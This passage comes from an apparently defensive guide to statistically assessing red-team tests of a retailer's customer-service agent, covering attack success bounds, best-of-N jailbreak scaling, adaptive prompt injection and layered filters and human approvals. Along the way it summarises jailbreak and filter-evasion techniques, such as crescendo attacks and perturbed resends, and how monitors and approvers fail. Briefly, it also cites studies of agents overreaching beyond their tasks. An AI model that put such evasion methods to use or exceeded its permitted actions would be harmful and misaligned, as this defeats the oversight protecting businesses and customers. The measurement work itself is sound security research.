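p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalised it in 1983. Under this bound, the retailer's 1% threshold for refunds requires about 300 attempts without a success (299 by exact calculation). For customer records, the risk assessment allows at most 0.01% of campaigns to succeed, which requires about 30,000 simulated campaigns without a success.

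A few successes do not rule out passing, but they raise the number of attempts needed:

| Successes | Attempts needed to show at most 1% | Campaigns needed to show at most 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 105,000 |

The retailer has to choose the number of attempts before testing starts. If the testers add attempts each time one succeeds and stop as soon as the result looks good enough, a bad agent will pass more than 5% of the time.

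Three hundred refund attempts would take a few days. Thirty thousand campaigns of 15 conversations each would require 450,000 conversations, more than any team of human testers could run. An automated attacker that needed 0.6 hours per campaign, the average search time in the AgentDojo study, would take about two years on one machine. The retailer could rent many machines, but it would still have to find 30,000 campaigns different enough to count separately.

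A judge that misses successful attacks also weakens a clean result. If it detects 90% of them, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.9 × n), so the retailer needs about 333 clean attempts to bring the bound down to 1%. If the judge missed as many as GPT-4o-mini did in the human comparison, the retailer would need 500.

Kaur also calculates how much evidence a clean result provides. She uses the example of a test with 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench list, and compares two agents, one with half the other's rate of harm. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the better agent is about 14 times as likely to produce a clean result. If they are 0.01% and 0.005%, it is only 3% more likely to do so, and a clean result gives the retailer almost no evidence about which agent it has.

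Better attacks can provide more information than extra prompts. In another of Kaur's calculations, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time on an unsafe agent and 10% of the time on a safe one, so it is nine times as likely to fail on the safe agent. Testers would need about 4,400 failures in a row to get the same evidence from fixed prompts that succeed 0.1% of the time on the unsafe agent and 0.05% of the time on the safe one. Her percentages are illustrative, and nobody knows the corresponding figures for the retailer's agent. The testers can roughly estimate the campaign's success rate on an unsafe agent by attacking a copy of the retailer's agent with its protections removed, much as they tried the automated attacker on a weak model.

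### Why 300 rewordings are not 300 trials

The 3/n rule is correct only if the attempts are independent, because it multiplies together the chances that each one fails. Suppose a tester writes ten attacks and a model rewords each of them 30 times. If the agent ignores one version of a fake notice from head office, it will probably ignore most of the others. If all 300 attempts fail, the tester has learned a lot about those ten ideas but nothing about attacks based on other ideas.

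Survey statisticians measure this with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses for a similar problem:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of attempts in each family of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between the results within a family. It is 0 if the attempts have nothing in common and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective number of independent trials. For ten families of 30 attempts with no successes, the approximate results are:

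| Correlation within a family | Effective trials | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Even a weak correlation makes the agent fail the 1% threshold. If no attack succeeds, the retailer can't estimate the correlation from the test, because every result is the same. The retailer has to estimate it from a weaker agent on which some attacks worked, or assume a cautious value.

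Running the same text again adds even less variety than rewording it. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times on a simulated application. Many attacks almost never worked, while others succeeded much more often. The 50 repeats show how reliable an attack is, which matters to a criminal who wants to reuse it. But the 19,200 attempts contain only 384 different attacks, and the uncertainty about untested attacks depends mainly on the number of attacks tested.

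When some attempts succeed, the testers can calculate an interval that accounts for similar results within families. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes clustered standard errors, which treat a family as a single observation if its results always agree and as separate observations if they are unrelated. The testers can also use a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole families at random, with replacement, thousands of times and measures how much the success rate varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, redraws whole papers in this way and varies the judge's sensitivity and specificity in the same step, so its intervals include uncertainty from both the sample of papers and the judge's accuracy.

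Ten families are too few for the standard-error method. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters, below which the calculated standard errors tend to be too small. In simulations in *Position*, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals of the right width at every sample size. The retailer's simplest remedy is to collect more families. Three hundred attacks based on different ideas from several testers, each tried once, give far more information than ten attacks with 30 versions each, although testers who have read the same list of known attacks will still produce some overlap.

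### Which attacks and scenarios the bound covers

An upper bound of 1% applies to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. If the 300 attempts came from a public list, the retailer has learned that at most about 1% of attacks like those on the list would succeed. An attacker who revises his text may succeed far more often, since the published defences that stopped 99% of fixed attacks failed against more than 95% of adaptive ones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on statistical bounds for AI agents, warns that such bounds depend on assumptions the tests do not check, and that the main risk is treating them as unconditional safety claims.

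The retailer's report should therefore give the source of the attacks beside each bound. A reader can assess a claim such as "no successes in 300 attempts by three testers who knew only what a customer knows." The bound does not apply to an automated search, because the search looks for the strongest attack instead of drawing attacks at random. The testers report those results separately.

They also report each scenario separately. In *INFUSE*, the rate, as scored by a model judge, ranged from 4.6% for an image-processing task to 51.6% for a technical-writing task. If the retailer spread 300 clean attempts evenly over ten scenarios, each scenario would have 30, enough to support an upper bound of only about 10%.

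Each of the ten bounds has a 5% chance of being too low, so if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 40%. For 95% confidence in all ten together, the retailer can use 99.5% bounds. The 3 in the rule then becomes 5.3, and a 1% bound takes about 530 clean attempts per scenario. The extra attempts are worthwhile where a wrong answer would be expensive, but the ordinary bound is probably enough for refunds, where the retailer will soon notice a mistake from the count of suspicious claims.

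Statistical models can share some information between scenarios without merging them into one average. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), uses such models to estimate how difficult each test item is and how much of the variation in results comes from each source. A retailer with a statistician could use one to see whether its results vary more between attacks or between repeats of the same attack, and plan its next round of tests accordingly.

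### When two rates can be compared

The retailer will eventually change the system prompt or receive a new model version, test again and want to know whether the agent has become more resistant. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates cannot support this kind of conclusion. They say the rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. Comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another, for example, would fail the first condition however many patients were in the trial.

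Their main example of a broken comparison is a published study that gave two jailbreaking methods different numbers of attempts. It reported that Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of goals and GCG on only 31%. For Generation Exploitation, the study generated 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the one that looked most successful, but for GCG it generated only one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the difference is weak evidence of which method is better. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated 160 plain requests 50 times each on a small Llama 2 model, with the randomness turned up, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in an earlier study had reached 88%, with a somewhat different judge.

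The retailer could make the same mistake between March and June. Suppose that in March a tester makes one attempt at each of 400 refund goals and succeeds on 8. In June, a tester with more time makes five attempts at each goal and succeeds at least once on 38. The rate has risen from 2% to 9.5%, but the agent may not have changed, because if each attempt still had a 2% chance, five attempts per goal would succeed at least once on about 9.6% of the goals.

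Comparisons can also mislead when some of the test goals aren't violations. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, on which models had "failed" 31% to 52% of the time without any attack. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited answering one and clearly allowed answering two, and that the other seven were borderline. If some of the retailer's June test orders qualify for a refund under the returns policy, the agent will be right to refund them, but those refunds will be counted as successful attacks and raise its attack success rate.

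Two attack success rates can be hard to compare even when the same judge scores both, because the judge can make different mistakes on each system. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, it catches 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, which gives a measured rate of 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly counts 16%, which gives 46%. Correcting each rate with the judge's sensitivity and specificity on that system brings both back to 50%.

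The retailer has to label a sample of replies from each version, even though reusing one calibration for both would save labelling. A new version may write longer or more apologetic replies than the old one, and the judge may not score both equally accurately. Fiedler found such a difference when he compared two models on multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro. On the biology questions, the same judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In one comparison, correcting the results with a shared calibration led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate.

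Repeating only the attacks that succeeded can also bias the result. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of task and attack that had succeeded in their own test software and replayed them in two commercial coding agents with the same models. 22% succeeded again. The different software probably explains much of the drop, but some of it may be due to chance, because the researchers selected attacks that had already worked once. If the retailer reran only the attacks that beat the March version, and each had a 20% chance of working, about 80% would fail in June even if nothing had changed. The retailer should run the whole set on both versions, preferably in the same week and with the same number of attempts.

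Running the same attacks on both versions also makes the comparison more informative, because it shows which attacks succeed on only one of them. Suppose 8 of 1,000 independent attacks succeed on the old version and 16 on the new one. If the 8 that succeed on the old version also succeed on the new one, the versions differ on 8 attacks, all of which the old version resists. A split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if the two were equally resistant. If no attack succeeds on both, the versions differ on 24 attacks, of which the old version resists 16 and the new one 8. A split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time if the two were equally resistant, so the retailer would need more attacks to tell which version is better.

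## Estimating the success of attackers who keep trying

A customer whose refund request fails can open a new chat and ask again, so the retailer also needs to know how often a whole campaign succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each conversation succeeds 0.8% of the time, as in the retailer's refund test, a customer who uses all 15 conversations in his budget gets the money about 11% of the time.

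The retailer should therefore check whether the returns desk's forecast of 20,000 dishonest refund attempts a year counts conversations or customers. If it counts conversations, a success rate of 0.8% would cost 6,400 euros a year, which is within the 8,000 the business owner will tolerate. If it counts customers, and each one keeps trying until they succeed or have had 15 conversations, the loss would be about 91,000 euros.

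The 0.01% limit for customer records already applies to campaigns. If each campaign has 15 attempts, the success rate per attempt has to be about 0.0007%, or one in 150,000, to stay below that limit.

### Why the average rate is not enough

Suppose 0.5% of attempts succeed in every scenario. A campaign of 100 independent attempts against one scenario then succeeds 39% of the time. Suppose instead that 5% of attempts succeed in one scenario out of ten and none succeed in the others. The average success rate per attempt is still 0.5%, but a campaign against the weak scenario succeeds 99% of the time and every other campaign fails, so only about 10% of campaigns succeed. Real agents can be just as uneven. In the Arena, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, all of them in 13 of the 37 scenarios.

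For a given average, the campaign rate is highest when all scenarios are equally weak. When one scenario is much weaker than the rest, most attempts against it come after the attacker has already succeeded, so they don't raise the campaign rate. Putting the average into the formula therefore gives a figure that is, if anything, too high, as long as the attacker stays on one scenario and does not improve. The retailer still can't tell from this figure which scenario is the weak one.

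*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats attackers who switch goals as a separate case. An attacker who picks a scenario at random for each of 100 attempts succeeds 39% of the time against either agent. A customer seeking a refund for his own kettle can't switch goals, but a criminal group after customer records will use any route that works.

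### How success grows over thousands of attempts

Much of the research on long campaigns goes back to *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* by Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024). Their software sent each of 159 harmful requests to a model up to 10,000 times, with small random changes to the text, and stopped when the model complied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, complied with 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unaltered. It complied with 41% when sent up to 100 altered versions of each request, and with 78% when sent up to 10,000.

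The growth was regular enough to forecast. It roughly followed a power law, in which −log(ASR@N) is proportional to N raised to a fixed negative power. (Here N is the number of attempts in a campaign, whereas in the risk assessment it was the number in a year.) Using only the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues forecast the success rate after 7,200 or 10,000 with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. Their forecasts were too low for the models that were easiest to break.

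A power law is surprising here, because on any single goal the chance that every attempt fails should fall exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that it does fall exponentially on each goal, and that a few very hard goals slow down the average. Three invented goals show how this works:

| Attempts | Campaigns that fail, goal with a 5% rate | Goal with a 0.5% rate | Goal with a 0.05% rate | Average |
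|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 95% | 99.5% | 85% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 61% | 95% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.7% | 61% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Up to 1,000 attempts, the average falls slowly because harder goals remain after the attacker has achieved the easier ones. By 10,000 attempts, the attacker has achieved even the hardest goal, and the average drops sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the average follows a power law only if enough goals have success rates close to zero. Consistent with this, in the Best-of-N data, attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded on every request within the allowed attempts, and their success rate rose faster than a power law.

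### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues turned this into a forecasting method called SABER. Testers first make n attempts at each goal and count the successes. They then fit a Beta distribution, a curve with two parameters, α and β, that describes how success rates vary from goal to goal. The fit uses the counts themselves, so it treats a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as hard but not necessarily impossible. Finally, the testers extrapolate to a longer campaign of N attempts:

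ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

A low α means that many goals are very hard, so extra attempts help the attacker less. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its formulas are consistent.)

Suppose the retailer's testers make 100 attempts at each of 200 refund goals, reach 20% of the goals at least once, and estimate α at 0.4. They would then forecast that 1,000 attempts at each goal would reach 1 − 0.8 × 0.1^0.4, or about 68%, of the goals. If α could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, the forecast ranges from about 60% to 75%.

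The short formula overestimates an attacker's success against an agent this resistant. It is accurate when β is small, but an ASR@100 of 20% with an α of 0.4 implies a β of about 134. The paper's correction for such cases adds β + (α − 1)/2 to both n and N, which lowers the forecast from 68% to 57%. The same α and β imply an average success rate of 0.3% per attempt. At that rate, the independence formula gives a 95% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, which is also the forecast for an attacker who picks a new goal each time.

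The retailer can also estimate how many attempts a campaign would need to reach half the goals. With the correction, the estimate is about 620. Feng and colleagues tested this kind of forecast three times, predicting the number of attempts needed to reach 95% of goals, and were off by between 4% and 19%.

### How accurate the forecasts are

To check SABER, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. They then forecast ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. Both figures are in the abstract and match the averages of the 12 results in the main table. The introduction's figure of 1.25 appears to be a mistake.

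The baseline applies the independence formula to each request's observed rate, so it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. In one of the 12 combinations, the true success rate was 88.0%, while the baseline forecast 65.4% and SABER forecast 88.9%. SABER's largest error was about six percentage points. When SABER is wrong, it tends to underestimate the attacker's success rate.

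These tests do not cover an agent like the retailer's. Both models were chat models without tools, and the attacks eventually succeeded on at least 72% of the requests in every combination. The fitted β never exceeded about 16, far below the 134 in the refund example. The Beta distribution also passed the paper's statistical check in only 9 of the 12 combinations.

Other researchers doubt the power law itself. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), Biroli found that the exponent keeps rising as attempts increase, so a forecast with a fixed exponent will tend to be too low. He fitted several methods to at most 100 attempts and compared their forecasts with results for up to 10,000. On two small open models, the Beta method's estimate of the share of goals still unbroken was typically off by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, and his own model's by a factor of about 1.2. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language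 Models* (2026) proposes that growth becomes exponential under stronger attacks, but Biroli attributes the apparent change to small test sets that run out of hard goals, as in the last row of the table of invented goals. The retailer can reasonably use 100 attempts to make a rough forecast for 1,000, but a forecast for 100,000 would be guesswork.

SABER also needs some attempts to succeed. If every attempt on customer records fails, it has no spread of success rates to fit, and the retailer has only an upper bound. The 1% bound from 300 failed attempts becomes 14% for a campaign of 15 attempts, which is 1,400 times the limit for customer records.

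When planning a test, the retailer should usually add goals before adding attempts per goal. In simulations with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals. The retailer is unlikely to think of 1,000 refund goals, so it can use its remaining attempts to test each goal more times.

### Attempts that repeat one another

These formulas all assume that attempts are independent, which is often wrong when an attacker resends the same text. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured attacks on one small open model and estimated that an attacker who knew the best type of attack would succeed about half the time. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have a 99.9% chance of at least one success, but the estimate for sending a single text ten times was 93.6%. The samples were small and the raw log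 no longer exists, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Hughes and colleagues also found that resending the same request worked much less well than sending altered versions. If the retailer's testers resend one message 100 times, they will probably underestimate the success of an attacker who rewrites it.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for repeated responses by dividing the number of distinct responses to each goal by the number of attempts. The median ratio in its main tests was between 0.97 and 1.00. If the retailer finds only 12 distinct responses among 100 attempts, it should not present the result as ASR@100. A high ratio is necessary but not sufficient, since an agent can word the same refusal in 100 ways.

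### Attackers who learn

An attacker who reads each refusal and changes his approach doesn't have a fixed success rate. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web content, tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. Each attack started with an injection from the benchmark, which the attacker could revise for up to 64 attempts in total. The last column applies the independence formula to the first column and is not from the benchmark.

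| Agent's model | Original injection | Up to 64 adaptive attempts | 64 attempts by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 85% |

The formula greatly overestimates the attacker's success against Sonnet 5 and greatly underestimates it against GPT-5.5. A plausible reason is that a few tasks were easy for the attacker on Sonnet 5 and many of the rest stayed hard, whereas on GPT-5.5 the attacker found wordings that worked much better than the original. GPT-5.5 looks four times as resistant as Sonnet 5 after one attempt, but after 64 attempts the attacker has succeeded on twice as many tasks against GPT-5.5 as against Sonnet 5.

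The attacker's success rate also depended on his goal. When he only wanted a particular answer, he succeeded on 40.57% of tasks with Sonnet 5 and 81.43% with GPT-5.5. When he needed the agent to change something in an application, he succeeded on 7.90% and 28.52%. The retailer therefore needs separate campaign estimates for embarrassing promises, which are answers, and refunds, which are changes in an application.

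Automated attackers don't always improve with feedback, however. In early experiments for *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attacker that saw the results of its earlier attempts did no better over ten turns than independent repeats of its first turn would have. The retailer should make the same comparison before calling its own automated attacker adaptive.

The testers have no reliable shortcut for an attacker who does learn, so they have to run whole campaigns and record the attempt at which each one first succeeds. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports ARR@k, the share of scenarios that resist k adaptive attempts. If the retailer runs 200 adaptive refund campaigns of 15 conversations and 30 succeed, its ARR@15 is 85%. The uncertainty in that estimate depends on the number of campaigns, regardless of how many conversations each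 one contains.

### Goals outside the sample and blocked accounts

The fitted α and β describe the goals that the testers chose. When Feng and colleagues used a random 80 of their 159 requests, the average error rose only from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and with 40 it was 2.9. But both samples came from the same list, so these results don't show how accurate the forecast is for goals that aren't on it. If the retailer's testers never ask for a refund to a different card, the forecast doesn't cover that trick, and the customers who keep trying are most likely to find it.

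Some goals may also be impossible, such as a refund above the payment system's fixed limit. In SABER's standard form, every goal is achievable with enough attempts, so the forecast always approaches 100%. Feng and colleagues describe a variant in which attackers never achieve a fixed share of goals, so the forecast levels off below 100%. A hundred failed attempts aren't enough to tell an impossible goal from one that attackers achieve once in 10,000 attempts, so the retailer should set the share of impossible goals from what it knows about its own software.

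The retailer can also limit N by blocking the attacker's account. In the refund example, the fitted curve gives a success rate of 20% after 100 attempts but only about 3% after ten. If the retailer reliably blocked customers after ten suspicious conversations, the 3% figure would apply to each attacker with one account. An attacker with ten accounts would still have 100 attempts, and would keep everything he had learned from earlier ones. Blocking also doesn't stop attempts that nobody recognises as suspicious, or prevent attackers from practising on another company's agent.

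### Attacks that work once and attacks that work every time

ASR@k counts an attack that works once in ten attempts the same as one that works all ten times. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, propose a stricter measure that counts an attack only if it succeeds in all k attempts. If an attack works with probability p, the chance that all k attempts succeed is pᵏ. With a p of 20% and ten attempts, that is about one in ten million, while the chance of at least one success is 89%.

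A p of 20% is realistic. When Hughes and colleagues took texts that had already worked and sent them again, the texts worked only about 20% of the time.

In tests by Monteuuis and colleagues, requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered attack success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop came from inconsistent judging of borderline replies, not from unreliable attacks, and it disappeared when the researchers set the judge's randomness to zero. These experiments used open models, and some used only ten prompts, so the size of the drop may differ elsewhere. To find out whether an attack on its agent is reliable, the retailer has to repeat the attack itself and check the payment ledger each time.

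A single successful data leak costs the retailer 500,000 euros, even if the attack never works again. The retailer should therefore judge the customer-records scenario by the chance of at least one success in the longest attack campaign it expects. An attack that worked once and failed on the next 20 attempts still needs a fix.

For refund fraud, reliability matters more, because each success costs only 40 euros and the large losses come from repetition. The retailer estimated that it would lose 200,000 euros if 5,000 people copied a refund trick, assuming the trick worked every time. If it works 20% of the time and each customer tries it once, the loss is 40,000 euros. If each customer can try up to five times, 67% of them get a refund and the loss rises to about 134,000 euros. The stricter measure would give this trick a score close to zero, so the retailer should keep using the rate per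 attempt to check its refund threshold and use the stricter measure to decide which attacks to fix first.

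## How permissions, filters and approvals change the estimate

Without changing the model, the retailer can add controls that block many of the attacks its testers found. Each control mainly lowers one part of the loss formula from the risk assessment: the number of attempts, the share that succeed or the loss from each success.

| Control | What it lowers | How testers check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
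| Permission limit | Loss per success | Call the tool directly with forbidden values | Another tool or key reaches the same data or money |
| Spending cap | Loss per success, and the total | Send many requests at the same moment | Requests arrive faster than the software counts them |
| Filter | Success rate | Run it on attacks that beat the model, and on honest messages | The attack reads like an ordinary request |
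| Human approval | Success rate | Plant bad requests in the normal queue | Approvers stop reading, or see only the agent's account |
| Rate limit | Number of attempts | Attack from several accounts and channels | The attacker opens more accounts |
| Account check | Number of attempts | Try new, borrowed and recovered accounts | The attacker takes over a real customer's account |

### Limits on permissions and spending

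A limit works best in the system that carries out the action. If the payment system rejects refunds above 50 euros, testers can send it amounts just below and just above that limit without involving the model, and they don't need hundreds of repeats. They should also send several requests at once, because software that checks a total before recording the latest payment can let through two refunds that together exceed the limit.

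A daily cap on automatic refunds limits the total loss when many people use the same trick, which a limit on each refund can't do. Suppose honest customers make 100,000 refund requests a year, worth about 11,000 euros a day. If 5,000 people used the trick over a weekend, it could cost 200,000 euros, but with a cap of 15,000 euros a day the agent could pay out at most 30,000. Once the agent reaches the cap, requests go to staff and honest customers have to wait. A prankster could also use up the cap on purpose.

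Permission limits need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which isolates an agent's tools from everything they could damage, as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring. Combinations of tools also need checking, because an action can be allowed on its own and still complete a sequence that the user forbade (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). If the retailer later lets its agent change delivery addresses and send free replacements, a customer could combine the two to send a stranger a free mixer.

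### Limits on attempts

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for agents, applies rate limits to both incoming requests and outgoing calls. The retailer needs both kinds. A limit on chats per account slows a customer who keeps trying to attack the agent, and a limit on outgoing emails slows someone who uses the transcript function for phishing.

The retailer can also offer refunds in chat only to signed-in customers with a delivered order, so an attacker has to make a purchase with each extra account. To measure the effect, the retailer gives testers ten accounts and a phone, and counts how many attempts they manage in a day with and without this restriction. Halving the attempts halves the expected loss, although each attempt is still as likely to succeed.

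An account check is only as strong as the process for recovering lost accounts. If an agent can reset passwords, an attacker can use it to take over a customer's account and then pass the check. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) cites a June 2026 KrebsOnSecurity report that hackers had used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts.

### Filters

A filter is a program or model that scans messages, fetched documents or tool calls and blocks those that look like attacks. Adaptive attackers have beaten many published filters, so a supplier's detection rate on a fixed list of attacks is a poor predictor of how well a filter will resist them. Syed and colleagues add that defences act at different layers and that their published results are not directly comparable.

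Some attacks exploit how a filter divides up the text it checks. TechTargetジャパン's *プロンプトインジェクションはなぜ防げない？* ("Why can't prompt injection be prevented?", 2026) describes crescendo attacks, which start with harmless conversation and escalate gradually. A filter that scores each message separately may let them all through. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe a similar weakness in filters that only allow questions about a company's own subject. An attacker can put a relevant and an irrelevant question in one message, and the filter has to accept or reject both.

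### Human approval

A person who approves refunds can catch what the model and the filter miss, but only if they read the requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an August 2026 Anthropic post about its programming agent, reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

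Anthropic also tested how well people block dangerous commands. The website Hyrax reports that they blocked only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used the comparison to justify making automated review the default, and computer commands are harder to judge than refunds, so the retailer shouldn't assume its own staff would do as badly. But it should test them late in a shift as well as early.

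Ordinary users also approve actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who decided on each action approved about 40% of the overreaching ones. Another group could write rules in advance, but chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and about 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead.

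Approvers do even worse when they depend on a compromised agent for information. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that an attacker had turned their agent against them. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the user's work and are quick to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 where users had switched on automatic approval and 31 where the approval prompt didn't make the effect clear.

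The retailer's approval screen should take the price, delivery date and earlier refunds from the order database, not from the agent's summary. Each approval should apply to one exact action, so that approval of a 45-euro refund cannot be used for a 54-euro refund. To measure how many attacks its approvers miss, the retailer plants bad requests among the normal ones without telling the approvers which are planted. If they approve 20 of 100 planted requests, the miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 29%.

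### Multiplying the layers

Suppose the model yields to 2% of refund attempts, the filter misses 10% of attacks and the approver misses 20%. If their failures are independent, the share of attempts that end in a wrong refund is

0.02 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0004, or 0.04%

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains layered defence with this multiplication, and notes that it needs correcting when the layers don't fail independently.

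The filter's 10% is an average over all attacks, most of which the model would have refused anyway. The retailer needs to know how many the filter misses among the 2% that beat the model. Those attacks often look like part of the task, as the tests on GPT-5 suggested, and a filter is likely to let such text through. If it misses 60% of them, the result is

0.02 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.0024, or 0.24%

which is six times higher. The filter can still miss only 10% of attacks overall, so its average gives no hint of the problem.

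Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for two layers that see the same input. If they fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then both fail with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

For failure rates of 2% and 10%, the square root is 0.042, so a correlation of 0.24 adds one percentage point to the 0.2% expected from independent failures. The total of 1.2% is six times the independent figure, even though the correlation looks weak.

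An inattentive approver raises the estimate again. If staff missed 86.4% of bad requests, as people did with the dangerous commands, about 1.04% of attempts would succeed. On 20,000 attempts a year, the expected loss would rise from 1,920 euros to about 8,300, just over the 8,000 that the business owner tolerates.

### What happens when researchers measure the layers together

Layers that work in different ways can fail almost independently. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a set of fixed rules and several model judges on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. The rules missed 13.4% and one judge missed 10.5%. If those misses were independent, 1.4% of the actions would have got past both, and 1.3% did. Two judges each missed 10.5%, so 1.1% would have got past both if their misses were independent, but 5.2% did. A retailer that buys a second AI filter to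 back up the first may therefore get much less extra protection than it would expect from multiplying the two miss rates.

Yang's results do not prove that rules and judges fail independently, because the attacks were not adaptive and the formal tests could not establish independence. A layer that works differently from the others also has to be effective itself. The rules missed 52.9% of the bad actions in a field they weren't written for, compared with about 6% in the other two sets.

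Improving one layer may not improve the whole chain. Extra rules cut the rule set's own miss rate by a fifth, but caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed. The measured miss rate also depended on how doubtful cases were counted. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human, and its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. The lower figure holds only if somebody reads the referrals and stops the bad actions.

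Alotaibi and Ahmed tested combinations of jailbreak defences on small, old models. When they attacked six defences separately, 47% of the harmful requests got past every one. When they attacked the six combined, 57% succeeded. The best single defence had let through 65%, so adding the other five cut successful attacks by 8 percentage points, less than half the 18 points the separate tests implied. They also tested four pairs of defences, and none did better than the stronger defence in the pair did alone.

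Most of the safeguards in the full set of seven blocked little. On 800 attack texts, two blocked nothing and two blocked 7 and 30, while the strongest, a separate model trained to spot harmful text, blocked 786. But when that model was the only safeguard, the attack success rate rose from 3% to 19% with a different kind of attacker. A retailer relying on one good filter should test it with more than one attack method.

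### Testing the chain with each layer removed

The retailer has to run the same attacks on the complete agent and on versions with one control switched off. With the figures from the worked example, 10,000 refund attempts would give these results:

| Controls switched on | Wrong refunds | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2% |
| Filter | 120 | 1.2% |
| Approver | 40 | 0.4% |
| Filter and approver | 24 | 0.24% |

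The approver removes 96 of the 120 wrong refunds that get past the filter. The filter removes only 16 of the 40 wrong refunds that would get past the approver, although it catches 90% overall. The 95% interval for the complete chain is about 0.16% to 0.36%, which excludes the 0.04% that simple multiplication gives.

Testers can get all the counts from one run by having the filter record its verdicts without blocking anything. This works for a fixed list of attacks, but an adaptive attacker changes tactics when the filter blocks a message, so adaptive tests also need runs with blocking turned on. The approver should see the surviving attacks mixed with honest requests at roughly the rate expected in production, because someone who sees only attacks will be unusually alert.

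### The cost to honest customers

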